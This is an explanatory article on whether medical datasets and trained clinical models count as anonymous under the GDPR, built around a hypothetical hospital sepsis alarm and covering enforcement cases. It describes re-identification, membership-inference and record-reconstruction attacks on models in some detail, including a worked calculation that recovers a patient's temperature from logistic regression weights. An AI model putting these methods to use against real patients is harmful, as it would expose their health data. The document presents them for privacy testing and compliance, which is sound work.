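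A medical image file usually includes the patient's name and the date, and some scanners also write them onto the picture. Software can remove them from both places, but the body in the image may still identify the patient. In *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software*, Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues (2019) reconstructed faces from the head scans of 84 volunteers and used face-recognition software to compare them with photographs. The software picked the right person for 70 of the volunteers (83%).

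Hospitals can remove the face from a head scan to help anonymise it, but they can't do this with a chest X-ray. *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature of medical chest X-ray data* (Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network trained to tell whether two chest X-rays show the same person. It was right about 96% of the time. To identify a patient this way, an attacker would still need another X-ray of the patient with a name on it. A member of the public is unlikely to have one, but a company that buys images from several hospitals quite possibly would.

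Data about patients with rare diseases may be hard to anonymise because so few people have the same condition. If only twelve people in a country have a condition, the diagnosis and an approximate age may be enough to identify one of them, especially if that patient has spoken about it online. The EDPB considers a dataset anonymous only if the anonymisation works for everyone in it, so one identifiable patient can make the whole dataset personal data unless the controller separates the affected records from the rest.

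The group could delete the rare cases, but the alarm would learn nothing from those patients. A better solution is to keep their records in a separate set and ask these patients for explicit consent, which is feasible for a dozen people. The group must keep the two sets apart when it trains the model, or treat the combined set as personal data.

### What anonymisation costs a model that must be retrained

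A one-off study can use a single anonymous snapshot, but the sepsis alarm needs new data every three months, and full anonymisation breaks the link between a patient's old and new records. If a patient leaves hospital in March, apparently well, and returns with sepsis four days later, engineers can use coded records to connect the two visits and correct the first label. With anonymous records, the visits appear to belong to two different people, so the first stays wrongly labelled as healthy.

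The same problem can distort validation. If one of her visits ends up in the training data and the other in the validation data, the model is partly tested on a patient it was trained on, so its accuracy may look better than it is. Engineers normally prevent this by keeping all of a patient's records in the same set, but to do that they need to know which records belong to the same person.

Errors in individual records also can't be corrected after anonymisation. If a laboratory discovers that it mixed up two patients' samples, nobody can find those patients' records in the anonymous set. Engineers can at most remove the whole batch, if the data still show which batch each result came from.

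A patient also cannot withdraw her record once nobody can find it. If the group relies on consent, it should explain before anonymising that patients will no longer be able to withdraw their data from the anonymous copy, and give them time to decide. On the sepsis form, the group promises to leave withdrawn data out of every later version. It cannot keep that promise with a fully anonymous training set, so it would have to change the form and ask patients again.

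Records that are anonymous only for the company are easier to manage, because the group still has the key. It can send the company a list of codes to delete, or new readings under an existing code. But new readings make a patient's record longer and more distinctive, so the group has to repeat the assessment before sending them.

Regular releases carry a further risk, because people can compare them. In the EDPB's example, six engineers earn €550,000 in total and a report on five of them gives €480,000, so the sixth earns €70,000. Similarly, if the April dataset otherwise differs from the January one only by adding new patients, a record that has disappeared probably belongs to someone who withdrew. Anyone who knows that Maria withdrew in February may then be able to pick out her record in the January dataset.

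The group is better off using coded records under a valid Article 9 exception for its own alarm, because it can then correct labels and honour withdrawals. Anonymous data suit the company's product better if one new snapshot a year is enough and the most important training records are not those of patients with rare conditions.

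## Testing whether the trained model is anonymous

The hospital group trains its own alarm on coded records, which are personal data, but the finished alarm is a set of weights. If nobody can realistically learn anything about a training patient from the weights, the GDPR does not apply to the weights. The group could then license the alarm to other hospitals, or keep using it after a patient withdraws consent, without needing an Article 9 exception to hold the model. Scoring a new patient would still use that patient's data. Only some models meet this condition for anonymity, so the group has to test its own.

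### How weights can reveal a patient

Suppose one column of the sepsis dataset marks a rare metabolic disorder, and only one of the 160,000 training patients has it. Every other record has a zero in that column, so only her record affects the column's weight. Training makes the weight positive if she had sepsis and negative if she did not. Anyone who sees the weights and knows that she is the patient with the disorder can tell whether she had sepsis, even though the model stores no records.

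Neural networks can reveal patients less visibly. They have enough weights to fit the quirks of individual records, and their predictions are often slightly more confident for patients they were trained on than for similar new ones. An attacker can look for that difference using only the model's predictions. Knolle, Menten and colleagues did this in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (2026) with models trained on seven clinical datasets.

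### The EDPB's standard

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepts that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even if nobody designed the model to reveal them. It treats a model as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant that someone could extract data about patients in the training set directly from the model, or obtain them through queries, intentionally or not. As with datasets, the assessment covers the means of identification reasonably likely to be used, including by people who were never meant to have access to the model.

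Both likelihoods must be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a good average result is not enough. The opinion gives no figure for "insignificant". Under the opinion, an internal model may need less testing than a public one, which strangers can attack in unknown ways.

The EDPB tells authorities to look for evidence such as:

- how the developer chose the training data and removed what it did not need
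- training methods that limit memorisation, such as regularisation, which discourages extreme weights, or differential privacy
- the ratio of training data to parameters
- who attacked the model, when and how, and with what results
- any impact assessment and the data protection officer's advice
- what the developer told the model's users about remaining risks

The sepsis model has about 3,000 training records for each of its weights. A neural network with 1.5 million parameters would have about nine parameters for each record, so it could memorise much more of the training data. But the weight for the rare disorder shows that neither ratio is enough to determine whether a model is anonymous.

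Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks the test included. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the developer's measures were effective, it can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. The opinion relies on the 2014 anonymisation criteria. The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 are meant to replace those criteria, so a developer should check its assessment against the final version.

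### The Hamburg authority's opposing view

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data, partly because they split text into tokens, chunks that are usually smaller than words (Hamburg DPA, 2024). A trained model "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals", according to the passage quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024). On this view, storing a language model does not count as processing personal data, but a system built on it must comply with the GDPR whenever it handles such data (datenrecht.ch, *Take-Aways (AI)*).

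This would be convenient for developers, and it directs attention to the outputs, where most people would notice harm. But splitting information into pieces does not make it anonymous if someone can put it back together. The EDPB makes a similar point about data whose link to a person is obscured by encoding. Germany's federal authority, the BfDI (2025), states that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

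The Hamburg authority seems to have abandoned its view. Pesch (2025) reports, citing two independent sources, that it did so expressly at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training. The argument about tokens would not have helped the sepsis group anyway, because a weight in a logistic regression can depend on a single patient.

### Membership, reconstruction and memorisation

In membership inference, an attacker who has a person's record tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. The attacker first trains reference models on similar data, some with the record and some without it, then runs the record through the real model and checks which group its confidence resembles. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) warns that models trained on small hospital cohorts often memorise more and so are easier to attack.

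How much a successful attack reveals depends on who was in the training data. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether immunotherapy will work. Membership of its training data reveals that the person has cancer. Membership of the sepsis dataset reveals only that someone was a patient of the group, which an attacker holding their hospital record would already know. The test is still useful because, according to *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025), it also gives an upper limit on how well other kinds of attack can work.

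Reconstruction recovers the contents of a record. *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (2026) considers logistic regression particularly exposed, because an attacker can sometimes calculate a record exactly. If engineers train a plain logistic regression to the end, its errors balance out for the constant and for each feature x:

Σ(p − y) = 0 and Σ(p − y)x = 0

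Here p is a patient's predicted probability of sepsis, y is 1 if the patient had sepsis and 0 if not, and the error is p − y. Suppose an attacker has the weights and all the training records except one. If the other patients' errors add up to 0.7, the missing patient's error must be −0.7 to bring the total to zero, so she had sepsis and the model gave her a risk of 30%. If the other patients' errors, each multiplied by that patient's temperature, add up to 27.3, her temperature was 27.3/0.7 = 39.0 degrees.

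An outsider will almost never have every record but one. The software company could, however, if one patient withdrew and it deleted her record but kept the others and the old weights. The calculation needs very precise weights, and if several patients withdraw together, it gives only totals for all of them. The risk is still a good reason to delete old versions of the model.

Verbatim memorisation matters for models that generate text, images or sequences. A tester enters the beginning of a training record and checks whether the model reproduces the rest. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) explains that the shorter the beginning needed, the easier the record is to extract. The sepsis alarm outputs only a risk score, so it cannot reproduce the text of a nurse's note.

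Models trained on genomes can face all three kinds of attack. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), a review of privacy methods, lists membership inference and model inversion among the threats to medical models generally. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker who enters part of a DNA sequence and tries to get the model to continue it with training data. Recovering a sequence also shows that it was in the training data, but a membership test can succeed when recovery fails. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) therefore uses separate tests for memorisation, recovery and membership.

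### How to read a membership test

Most reports give an AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Because the AUC is an average, it can be close to 0.5 even when an attacker could identify a few patients almost every time.

Knolle and colleagues therefore calculated a score for each record. They trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, and compared the models that had seen the record with those that had not:

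AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Here, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the confidence, on a log-odds scale, of models trained with the record (1) and without it (0). Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the means are 2 and 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the AUC is 0.92. If a small logistic regression trains in a minute, training 200 of them takes less than four hours.

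A report should also give the true-positive rate, the share of training records that the attack detects, at a very low false-positive rate. Suppose an attacker tests 5,000 training patients and 5,000 other people. With a true-positive rate of 12.4% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack correctly flags 620 training patients and wrongly flags only 5 other people. If only 100 of the 10,000 people were in the training data, it would flag about 12 correctly and 10 wrongly, so each positive result would be much less certain.

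*Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* describes this measure as consistent with the GDPR's "reasonably likely" standard. Knolle and colleagues warn that combining everyone's results can hide exposed patients, even at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Scores for individual patients fit the EDPB's standard better because that standard applies to each person.

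Some test results overstate the risk. If the training records come from one hospital and the comparison records from another, the attack may only be telling the hospitals apart. Scores for individual patients can also mislead, because testers usually take the highest score among a patient's records, so a patient with twenty scans is more likely to get a high score by chance. A good report includes a control in which testers assign membership at random.

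### Tests on medical models

Of the seven datasets that Knolle and colleagues tested, the emergency dataset is the closest to the sepsis project. It covers about 201,000 patients, and the models used 64 clinical features to predict whether a patient would be admitted to hospital. As in the other six datasets, the attack did little better than guessing on average but was highly successful for a small number of patients. Some of them remained vulnerable even when the attacker knew only basic details such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs.

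Records of patients from smaller groups were often easier to attack. Among the 1% of emergency records that were easiest to attack, patients insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, appeared 126% more often than in the whole dataset, Black patients 31% more often and cancer patients 18% more often. In a mammography dataset, images with suspicious tumour findings were almost 13 times as common among the records easiest to attack as in the whole dataset, although the models were trained to predict only breast density.

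Larger models exposed more people. On a set of skin images, the attack scored at least 0.95 for none of the patients with the smallest model but for one in ten with a much larger one. (The dataset did not identify patients, so the researchers counted each image as a different person.)

The researchers also attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models, using a single ready-made reference model and without training any models themselves. The attacks achieved AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The training and comparison images came from different hospitals, which may have helped the attacks, but the researchers point out that a real attacker would often be in the same situation.

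Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, examined how the choice of model affects the risk. They used chest X-rays from 15,000 patients in each of two collections. They converted the images into lists of numbers using existing large networks called encoders, then trained either a linear classifier, which is similar to logistic regression, or a small neural network on those numbers. The table shows results for one collection, CheXpert, where guessing would detect 0.1% of training records.

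| Encoder and classifier | Diagnostic AUC | Training records detected at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, linear | 0.733 | 0.5% |
| BiomedCLIP, small network | 0.731 | 1.6% |
| DINOv2, linear | 0.714 | 1.4% |
| DINOv2, small network | 0.715 | 5.3% |
| RAD-DINO, linear | 0.772 | 2.9% |
| RAD-DINO, small network | 0.766 | 12.4% |

The small networks exposed more records but diagnosed no better. In a single run with RAD-DINO, cutting training from 30 passes through the data to 5 reduced the detection rate from 12.6% to 2.5% without changing the diagnostic AUC of 0.770. RAD-DINO had been trained on CheXpert images before the experiment, but on the other collection its small network still exposed 7.2% of records.

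The most exposed patients had many findings, rare findings or images unlike other people's. Patients were not more exposed when an encoder captured their age, sex or race more clearly, and removing much of that information did not reduce exposure. The sepsis group therefore could not rely on deleting ethnic origin to protect the minority. These results are compatible with the differences between groups that Knolle and colleagues found, which they attribute partly to how few records some groups contribute.

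Results for a model that generates health records were more reassuring. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested EHRMamba2, which learned from a large US hospital dataset to predict the next codes in a patient's record. A membership attack showed no significant average difference between patients in the training data and others, though an average can miss a few exposed patients.

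They also checked whether the model would reveal sensitive diagnoses left out of the prompt. Given only basic facts such as age, it revealed none by their criterion. Given 50 codes from a patient's record, it correctly predicted a mental health diagnosis for 11% of the patients who had one. That isn't necessarily memorisation, because a doctor could also infer some diagnoses from the rest of the record. More worryingly, the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations for a 48-year-old whose prompt contained little beyond a history of falls.

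Tonekaboni and colleagues changed the age in the prompt to distinguish memorisation from inference. In the examples they show, the predictions stayed similar for people of similar ages, which suggests that the model was using a general pattern. Comparing the model with one trained without the patient's data would be a stronger test. The researchers also entered diagnoses that occurred only once in the training data and found two cases that needed further investigation.

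An encoder's outputs can also identify people. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) tested whether the numbers that encoders produce from brain scans could be used to link different scans of the same person. Re-identification rates remained high for every encoder, even when the researchers used only two to five scans per person. These numbers may therefore not be anonymous, even if a hospital shares them instead of the scans.

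### Training with differential privacy

Attack tests find weaknesses but cannot rule out a better attack. Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee instead. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, M the training method, and S any set of models it could produce. Training is differentially private with a budget of ε if:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Now let S be all the models that would lead an attacker to conclude that the record was in the training data. The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate. Whatever method the attacker uses:

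true-positive rate ≤ exp(ε) × false-positive rate

| Budget ε | Highest possible detection rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 14.8% |
| 8 | No useful limit, since the formula gives 298% |

A developer who advertises differential privacy with ε = 8 therefore guarantees practically nothing at this false-positive rate. The added noise makes known attacks harder, so the model may still resist them, but only tests can show whether it does.

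Engineers usually achieve differential privacy by changing each training step:

1. They calculate how each record in a batch would change the weights.
2. They clip each change. If its overall size exceeds a limit C, they shrink it to C, so no record can have an unusually large effect.
3. They add up the changes and add random noise in proportion to C.
4. They update the weights and add this step's privacy cost to the running total, which must stay within the budget.

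Most engineers use normally distributed noise, which requires adding a second parameter, δ, to the right-hand side of both inequalities in the guarantee. δ should be tiny, and Knolle and colleagues set it to one divided by the number of records, which would be 0.0006% for the sepsis dataset. Engineers also have to protect the averages and fill-in values they calculate from patients' records, since these can leak information.

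The differential privacy guarantee must cover patients rather than records. If it covers each record with ε = 1, a patient with four records has an effective budget of 4, which raises the limit on detection from 0.27% to 5.5%. Knolle and colleagues found that stronger differential privacy reduced the risk to patients, but at ε = 1 the risk to some patients still exceeded the limit for a single record. They recommend calculating the budget for each patient.

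Attacks on a trained model can measure exposure, but a failed attack does not prove differential privacy (*Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, 2026). A test report should therefore state ε and δ, whether the guarantee covers a single record or all of a patient's records, and how engineers calculated the privacy budget. The EDPB regards differential privacy as important evidence of anonymity but does not treat any single measure as conclusive.

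The noise can make a model less accurate. Knolle and colleagues cite recent studies in which strong privacy guarantees caused minimal loss of performance, but they conclude from their own results that a trade-off between privacy and performance is inevitable, particularly for rare diseases. Both can be true because a model can remain accurate on average while getting worse for a few patients.

Suppose each training step uses all the sepsis records and adds noise of about 10C. The model can still learn a pattern shared by thousands of patients, but twelve patients with a rare condition can together contribute at most 12C, barely more than the noise. These patients are often the ones who most need privacy protection. The group should train the alarm with several privacy budgets and compare its accuracy for the minority and for rare conditions, not just overall. Hospitals have not widely adopted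 differential privacy, according to Physics World (2026), so the group may have little practical experience to draw on.

### What federated learning leaves exposed

Federated learning avoids a central database of patients' records that someone could steal or use for another purpose. But it does not make the updates that hospitals share, or the finished model, anonymous.

Updates can reveal patients' data. If a hospital calculates an update to the sepsis model from a single patient, the change to the constant is proportional to p − y, and the change to each weight is proportional to (p − y)x. The coordinator can divide the second by the first to get x, the patient's exact temperature or blood result. This is harder when each update combines data from more patients. The hospitals can also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the coordinator only the sum of all their updates.

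Neither measure protects the finished model. Knolle and colleagues note that federated learning gives no protection against the attacks they studied, because those target a model after training. If five hospitals train the alarm together, someone can attack it in the same way as if one hospital had trained it on all the records. The hospitals can add differential privacy to limit this risk, but they still have to test the resulting model.

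### A new test for every version

Even if the January version of the alarm is anonymous, the April version may not be, because the new records may include the only patient with a certain disorder or engineers may have trained the model for longer. An attacker with both versions can also compare them. If the April version is noticeably less confident about one patient's record, she may have withdrawn her consent after the January version was trained.

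Each round of retraining on the same records also uses more of the privacy budget. By the simplest calculation, the budgets add up:

total ε = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ

A patient who signs the sepsis form in December 2026 may take part in about twenty rounds. At ε = 1 per round, her total would be 20, far too high to give a useful guarantee. To keep the total at 1, the group would have to limit ε to 0.05 per round. With more exact accounting and normally distributed noise, each of the twenty rounds needs only about √20, or 4.5, times as much noise as a single round with the same total guarantee.

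The group could instead start from the previous weights and train only on new patients, which would use each patient's privacy budget only once. But later versions would then retain traces of withdrawn patients, which the group promised to prevent by training from scratch. Differential privacy limits these traces but doesn't remove them. Updating the model once a year would be a simpler way to use less of the budget, if its accuracy declines slowly enough.

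Memorisation can also harm patients who return for care. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) found that training on a patient's old records can shift the model's predictions for that patient's later ones, even when their health has changed. A patient who was well in March and returns with early sepsis in June might get too low a risk score. Before each release, engineers can score returning patients with two versions of the model, one trained with their old records and one without, and compare the scores.

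For the sepsis alarm, the group should first look for weights that depend on only a few patients and merge or remove the corresponding columns. It can then run the membership test on 200 models with a random control and check the results for the most exposed patients individually. If the group plans to give the weights to other hospitals, the test should assume that attackers have them. Showing users only an alarm instead of an exact score makes attacks through queries harder but does not protect the weights.

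If a version fails, engineers can shorten the training, use a simpler model or add noise, and test it again. If it still fails, the group must treat the weights as patients' data. The group needs a legal basis and an Article 9 exception to keep running the model, and grounds for disclosure before it gives the weights to another hospital.

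## When a model was trained without a valid basis

Suppose the hospital group discovers in 2028 that its consent form was defective, so it never had an Article 9 exception for training the sepsis alarm. By then the alarm is running on the wards, and a second hospital has bought a copy. Whether the two hospitals may keep using it depends largely on whether the weights contain patients' data. The EDPB considered three situations of this kind in Opinion 28/2024.

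### Using the model afterwards

**If the same controller keeps using the model and the weights contain personal data**, an order to erase the unlawfully used data means the controller can no longer run the model. Without such an order, the authority decides case by case, considering whether training and use have separate purposes and how far the missing legal basis for training affects the lawfulness of use. If the controller relies on legitimate interest to run the model, the unlawful training counts against it when the authority weighs its interests against the patients'.

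**Another controller acquires the model, and the weights contain personal data.** The new controller is responsible for its own use of the model. The EDPB expects it to check before deployment whether the developer trained the model lawfully. How thorough this check must be depends partly on the risk to the people in the training data. If an authority or court has already found a breach, the new controller cannot claim that it did not know.

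If the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it, the GDPR does not apply to the weights, and the EDPB concludes that the unlawful training should not affect the model's later use. The developer must be able to demonstrate that the model is anonymous, and the data protection authority can still penalise the developer for the training. Scoring new patients needs its own legal grounds.

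Under the rule for anonymous models, a company could train a model on records it had no right to use, make the model anonymous and keep it. This benefit is short-lived if the model needs regular retraining. The company could go on using an anonymous version from January, but it could not train the April version on the same records.

The opinion also leaves open whether an authority can order a developer to delete an anonymous model. It lists erasing the model among the possible measures against unlawful training, and does not limit this to models that contain personal data. But the GDPR's power to order erasure covers only personal data. An authority would probably have to use a different power, and the developer would have a good argument against its use.

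This part of the opinion deals with a missing legal basis under Article 6 and does not analyse a missing Article 9 exception, so applying it to health data is an inference. The result is stricter for health data because a controller cannot rely on legitimate interest alone. The second hospital could argue that the healthcare exception also covers the weights because it needs the alarm to diagnose its own patients, but that argument is difficult to make about data from people it will never treat.

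National law can add restrictions. The EDPB cites a provision of Italy's data protection code that bars anyone from using data processed in breach of data protection rules. When the EDPB's opinion came out, IAPP, the news service of an association of privacy professionals, noted that it leaves much to the discretion of national authorities. The same alarm could therefore stay in use in one country and not in another.

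### What a hospital should ask before buying a model

The second hospital cannot inspect the training data, so it has to rely on documents. It should ask the seller for the following and keep the answers as evidence that it checked.

| Request | Reason |
|---|---|
| A list of the training datasets, with the supplier and dates of each | The hospital needs to rule out leaked records and know whose patients they describe. |
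| The legal basis and Article 9 exception for each dataset, with the consent form, permit or law | A seller that names only legitimate interest has not passed both tests. |
| A signed statement about investigations, rulings and data breaches | The EDPB mentions breaches and earlier rulings as things a buyer should consider. |
| Attack tests on the exact version for sale | A test of an older version may not hold for a retrained one. |
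| The EU declaration of conformity, once the AI Act requires one for the product | It states that the system complies with EU data protection law. |
| A record of how the seller removes withdrawn data from new versions | The hospital will receive updates for years. |

The declaration of conformity is the seller's own statement. The EDPB says authorities may take it into account but need not treat it as conclusive, so a hospital that asks for nothing else has done very little to check whether the model was trained lawfully.

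A seller might answer that it used "fully anonymised data from European partners". This answer leaves out which dataset was used, who anonymised the records and on what ground. If the seller says the details are trade secrets, the hospital can ask for an independent auditor to examine them in confidence. Small hospitals have little bargaining power on their own and would do better to make these requests through a joint purchasing body.

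The contract should oblige the seller to report any investigation or erasure order at once, supply a version trained only on lawfully used data, and let the hospital stop using the old one without paying for it. The hospital also needs a fallback, such as the warning score nurses already use, in case it has to switch off the alarm at short notice.

### Fines, bans and erasure

Under Article 58 of the GDPR, an authority that finds a breach can:

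- issue a reprimand
- order the controller to comply by a deadline
- restrict the processing temporarily or permanently, or ban it
- order the erasure of personal data
- impose a fine, alone or with other measures

Article 83 sets the maximum fine for breaching Article 6 or Article 9 at €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether authorities can fine public bodies. Germany generally exempts them, so a public hospital there could face an order but no fine.

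When a model was trained unlawfully, the EDPB suggests first erasing the records concerned. If that is not possible, an authority may order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model, or both, as long as this is proportionate. The authority can consider the gravity of the breach, the risk to people, the amount of data, the cost and technical difficulty of the measure, and whether retraining would solve the problem.

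If only 6,000 of the sepsis model's 160,000 training records had defective consent forms, the group could delete those records and retrain the model in minutes, so an authority would have little reason to demand more. If the forms for all 160,000 were defective, the group would have no records left to retrain on. A developer of a very large model could point to the enormous cost of retraining. An authority can legitimately consider that cost, but doing so gives more protection to developers who made their models hard to correct.

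In September 2026, the EDPB adopted draft *Guidelines 04/2026* on when to impose a fine in addition to, or instead of, other measures. Consultation closed on 13 November. An authority would apply the five steps to the hospital group roughly like this:

1. **Can this breach lead to a fine?** Yes, because the GDPR expressly provides for one when a controller breaches Article 9.
2. **Can the authority fine this organisation?** The group is the controller and is bound by Article 9. The software company, as processor, answers only for the duties that bind processors.
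3. **Was the breach intentional or negligent?** If it was neither, the authority cannot impose a fine. Using a consent form that nobody checked would probably be negligent.
4. **How serious was it?** A minor breach will generally lead to a reprimand at most. For anything else, there is a strong presumption in favour of a fine. The use of thousands of patients' records without an exception is unlikely to be minor.
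5. **Would a fine be effective, proportionate and dissuasive?** The authority can depart from the usual result if the case gives it a reason.

A fine alone would leave the unlawful model running, so an authority that wants to protect the patients also has to issue an order about the data or the model. Neither measure compensates the patients, who have to claim damages separately under Article 82 and show that the breach harmed them.

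### Clearview AI

The longest-running test of these powers involves Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs of faces from websites and social media. Its software turns each face into a biometric template, and police forces and other customers search the templates by uploading a picture. According to Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*, the database holds more than 60 billion images.

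The Italian and Greek authorities each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and both found breaches of Article 6 and Article 9. France also fined the company, and Fortune (2024) reported a Dutch fine of €30.5 million. noyb puts the fines from these four EU authorities at roughly €100 million and says Clearview challenged none of the decisions and ignored them, along with several bans.

Clearview AI had not paid the fines by October 2025, according to noyb's account in The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). It has no establishment in the EU and has not appointed the EU representative that Article 27 requires, which makes it harder to deliver legal documents. The Greek authority ordered Clearview to erase data and stop processing them, but Vlačihová reports that the decision could not be served.

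On 28 October 2025, noyb therefore filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. PPC Land reports that the complaint relies on Section 63 of Austria's Data Protection Act, which makes some data protection breaches a crime. If convicted, the managers could be arrested when they travel to Europe.

Clearview challenged its British fine of more than £7.5 million. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the ICO had no jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal partly reversed that ruling in October 2025. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the hearing on 19 to 21 October 2026. The Court of Appeal has to decide whether Clearview monitors people's behaviour or its processing relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether working for foreign states takes that processing outside UK law. The campaign group Privacy International argued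 that a private company cannot claim a foreign state's immunity. The court had not published a judgment by early December.

Clearview argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). If so, such an order threatens the company far more than fines that nobody has collected.

Collection can be slow even when a company has offices in the EU. *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Ireland's authority has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, but companies have paid barely €20 million. Irish fines become payable only after a court confirms them. A European hospital group could delay payment by going to court, but it could not ignore an order as Clearview has, because authorities can reach the group's staff, servers and bank accounts.

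### Health records that companies called anonymous

Recent French and Italian decisions on the commercial reuse of health records concern statistics and market studies, and the published accounts do not mention model training. But the companies built the kind of dataset a developer would want for training, and they defended it with the same argument a developer would probably make.

IQVIA, an American health data company, runs two French databases with information on tens of millions of people. One receives data from about 14,000 pharmacies and the other from several thousand doctors. According to the CNIL's *Health data* (2026), the French data protection authority had authorised both databases subject to conditions, and began inspections after a television programme led to complaints.

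In May 2026, the CNIL fined IQVIA's French subsidiary €5 million. Inspectors visited four pharmacies, and none had told customers that their data went to IQVIA. The pharmacy software passed on data even from customers who had refused. The company had no working procedure for handling patients' objections to the doctors' database. It had also used the pharmacy database for studies of its own that had no legal framework.

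IQVIA relied on *EDPS v SRB* to argue that the data were anonymous. The CNIL rejected this because each patient had a unique code linking their records over time, the records were very detailed, and someone could combine them with public information. It also noted that, before the judgment, the company had never disputed that the data were personal and had treated them as personal when applying for authorisations.

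The Italian authority fined another IQVIA subsidiary €7 million on 23 September 2026. The EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* lists Article 9 among the provisions at issue. *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the data came from 800 family doctors and covered about a million patients. As in France, each patient had one fixed code, and the company had called the data anonymous.

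The French Cegedim group made the same argument to the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, and lost. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the court upheld three fines in February 2026. The records combined age, sex, illnesses, prescriptions and exact consultation dates with codes for patients and identifiers for doctors. Because the data were personal and patients had not consented, the companies needed the CNIL's authorisation but never obtained it.

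One of the companies, Cegedim Santé, had also collected data unlawfully through its software for doctors. According to the EDPB's *Commercial prospecting*, when a participating doctor looked up a patient's insurance reimbursements, the software automatically copied the past twelve months of reimbursements into the patient's file, where the company could collect them.

| Company | Main finding | Sanction | Position |
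|---|---|---|---|
| IQVIA, France | Breached the conditions of its authorisations | €5 million, with orders backed by €10,000 for each day of delay | Security faults corrected; six months to fix patient information and objections |
| IQVIA, Italy | Unlawful processing of patients' health data | €7 million | 120 days to change how it obtains the data |
| Cegedim group, France | Used health data without authorisation | €1.8 million in total | Upheld by the Conseil d'État |

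A developer that buys coded records should look closely at the patient code, which makes the data valuable for prediction but was also a main reason the claims of anonymity failed. HSF Kramer thinks companies can still share coded data for AI training under *EDPS v SRB*, but only with strong evidence that the recipient cannot identify anyone.

In December 2024, Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a legal basis. A court in Rome annulled the sanction in 2026, according to ANCI Marche (2026), an association of Italian municipalities. The case dealt more directly with unlawful training than the IQVIA and Cegedim decisions do, although it was not mainly about special-category data.

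### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has repeatedly required companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, the company misled users about face recognition and used millions of faces from their photos to develop its own technology. Everalbum paid no fine, but it had to delete the face data of users who had not consented, along with any models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

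In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case about Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children. The US government alleged that the app had collected information such as weight and food intake from children under 13 without their parents' permission. The company paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data and any algorithms derived from them.

The FTC required similar deletions in later settlements. In 2023, Ring, Amazon's home camera company, had to delete models derived from customers' videos that it had reviewed unlawfully. That December, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance, after its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. It also had to delete the system's images and any algorithms developed from them.

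The FTC applies a simpler test in these orders than the EDPB does. It looks at whether a company used wrongly obtained data to build the model, and does not need to show that the weights still contain anyone's data. Everalbum could not have kept its algorithms by making the model anonymous. But the companies agreed to these terms, so the cases do not establish how far a court would let the agency go against a company that refused.

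None of the European decisions described here orders anyone to delete a trained predictive model. The Greek order against Clearview came closest, but it concerned data and never took effect. European authorities do not publish every decision, so an unpublished order may exist. The EDPB's opinion supports in principle the power to order deletion, and a small model trained entirely on unlawful health data would be a strong case for using it. If the model were a sepsis alarm, the authority would also have to consider the patients whom switching it off could harm, and might give the hospital time to replace it.

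### Signs that a basis is failing

A controller can often find the problem before an authority does. One sign is that the model's purpose has changed. If patients agreed to a sepsis warning, but the sales brochure for the sepsis alarm describes a general tool for managing hospital beds, the group is probably relying on consent it does not have. The dispute over Foresight was similarly about whether a permission for COVID-19 research covered a general health model.

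Missing consent records are easier to test for. The group can pick training records at random and ask staff to produce the dated consent and the form for each. If 5% of all records lack valid consent, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

If the records came from another company, its assurance that everyone agreed is no substitute, as Xandr learned.

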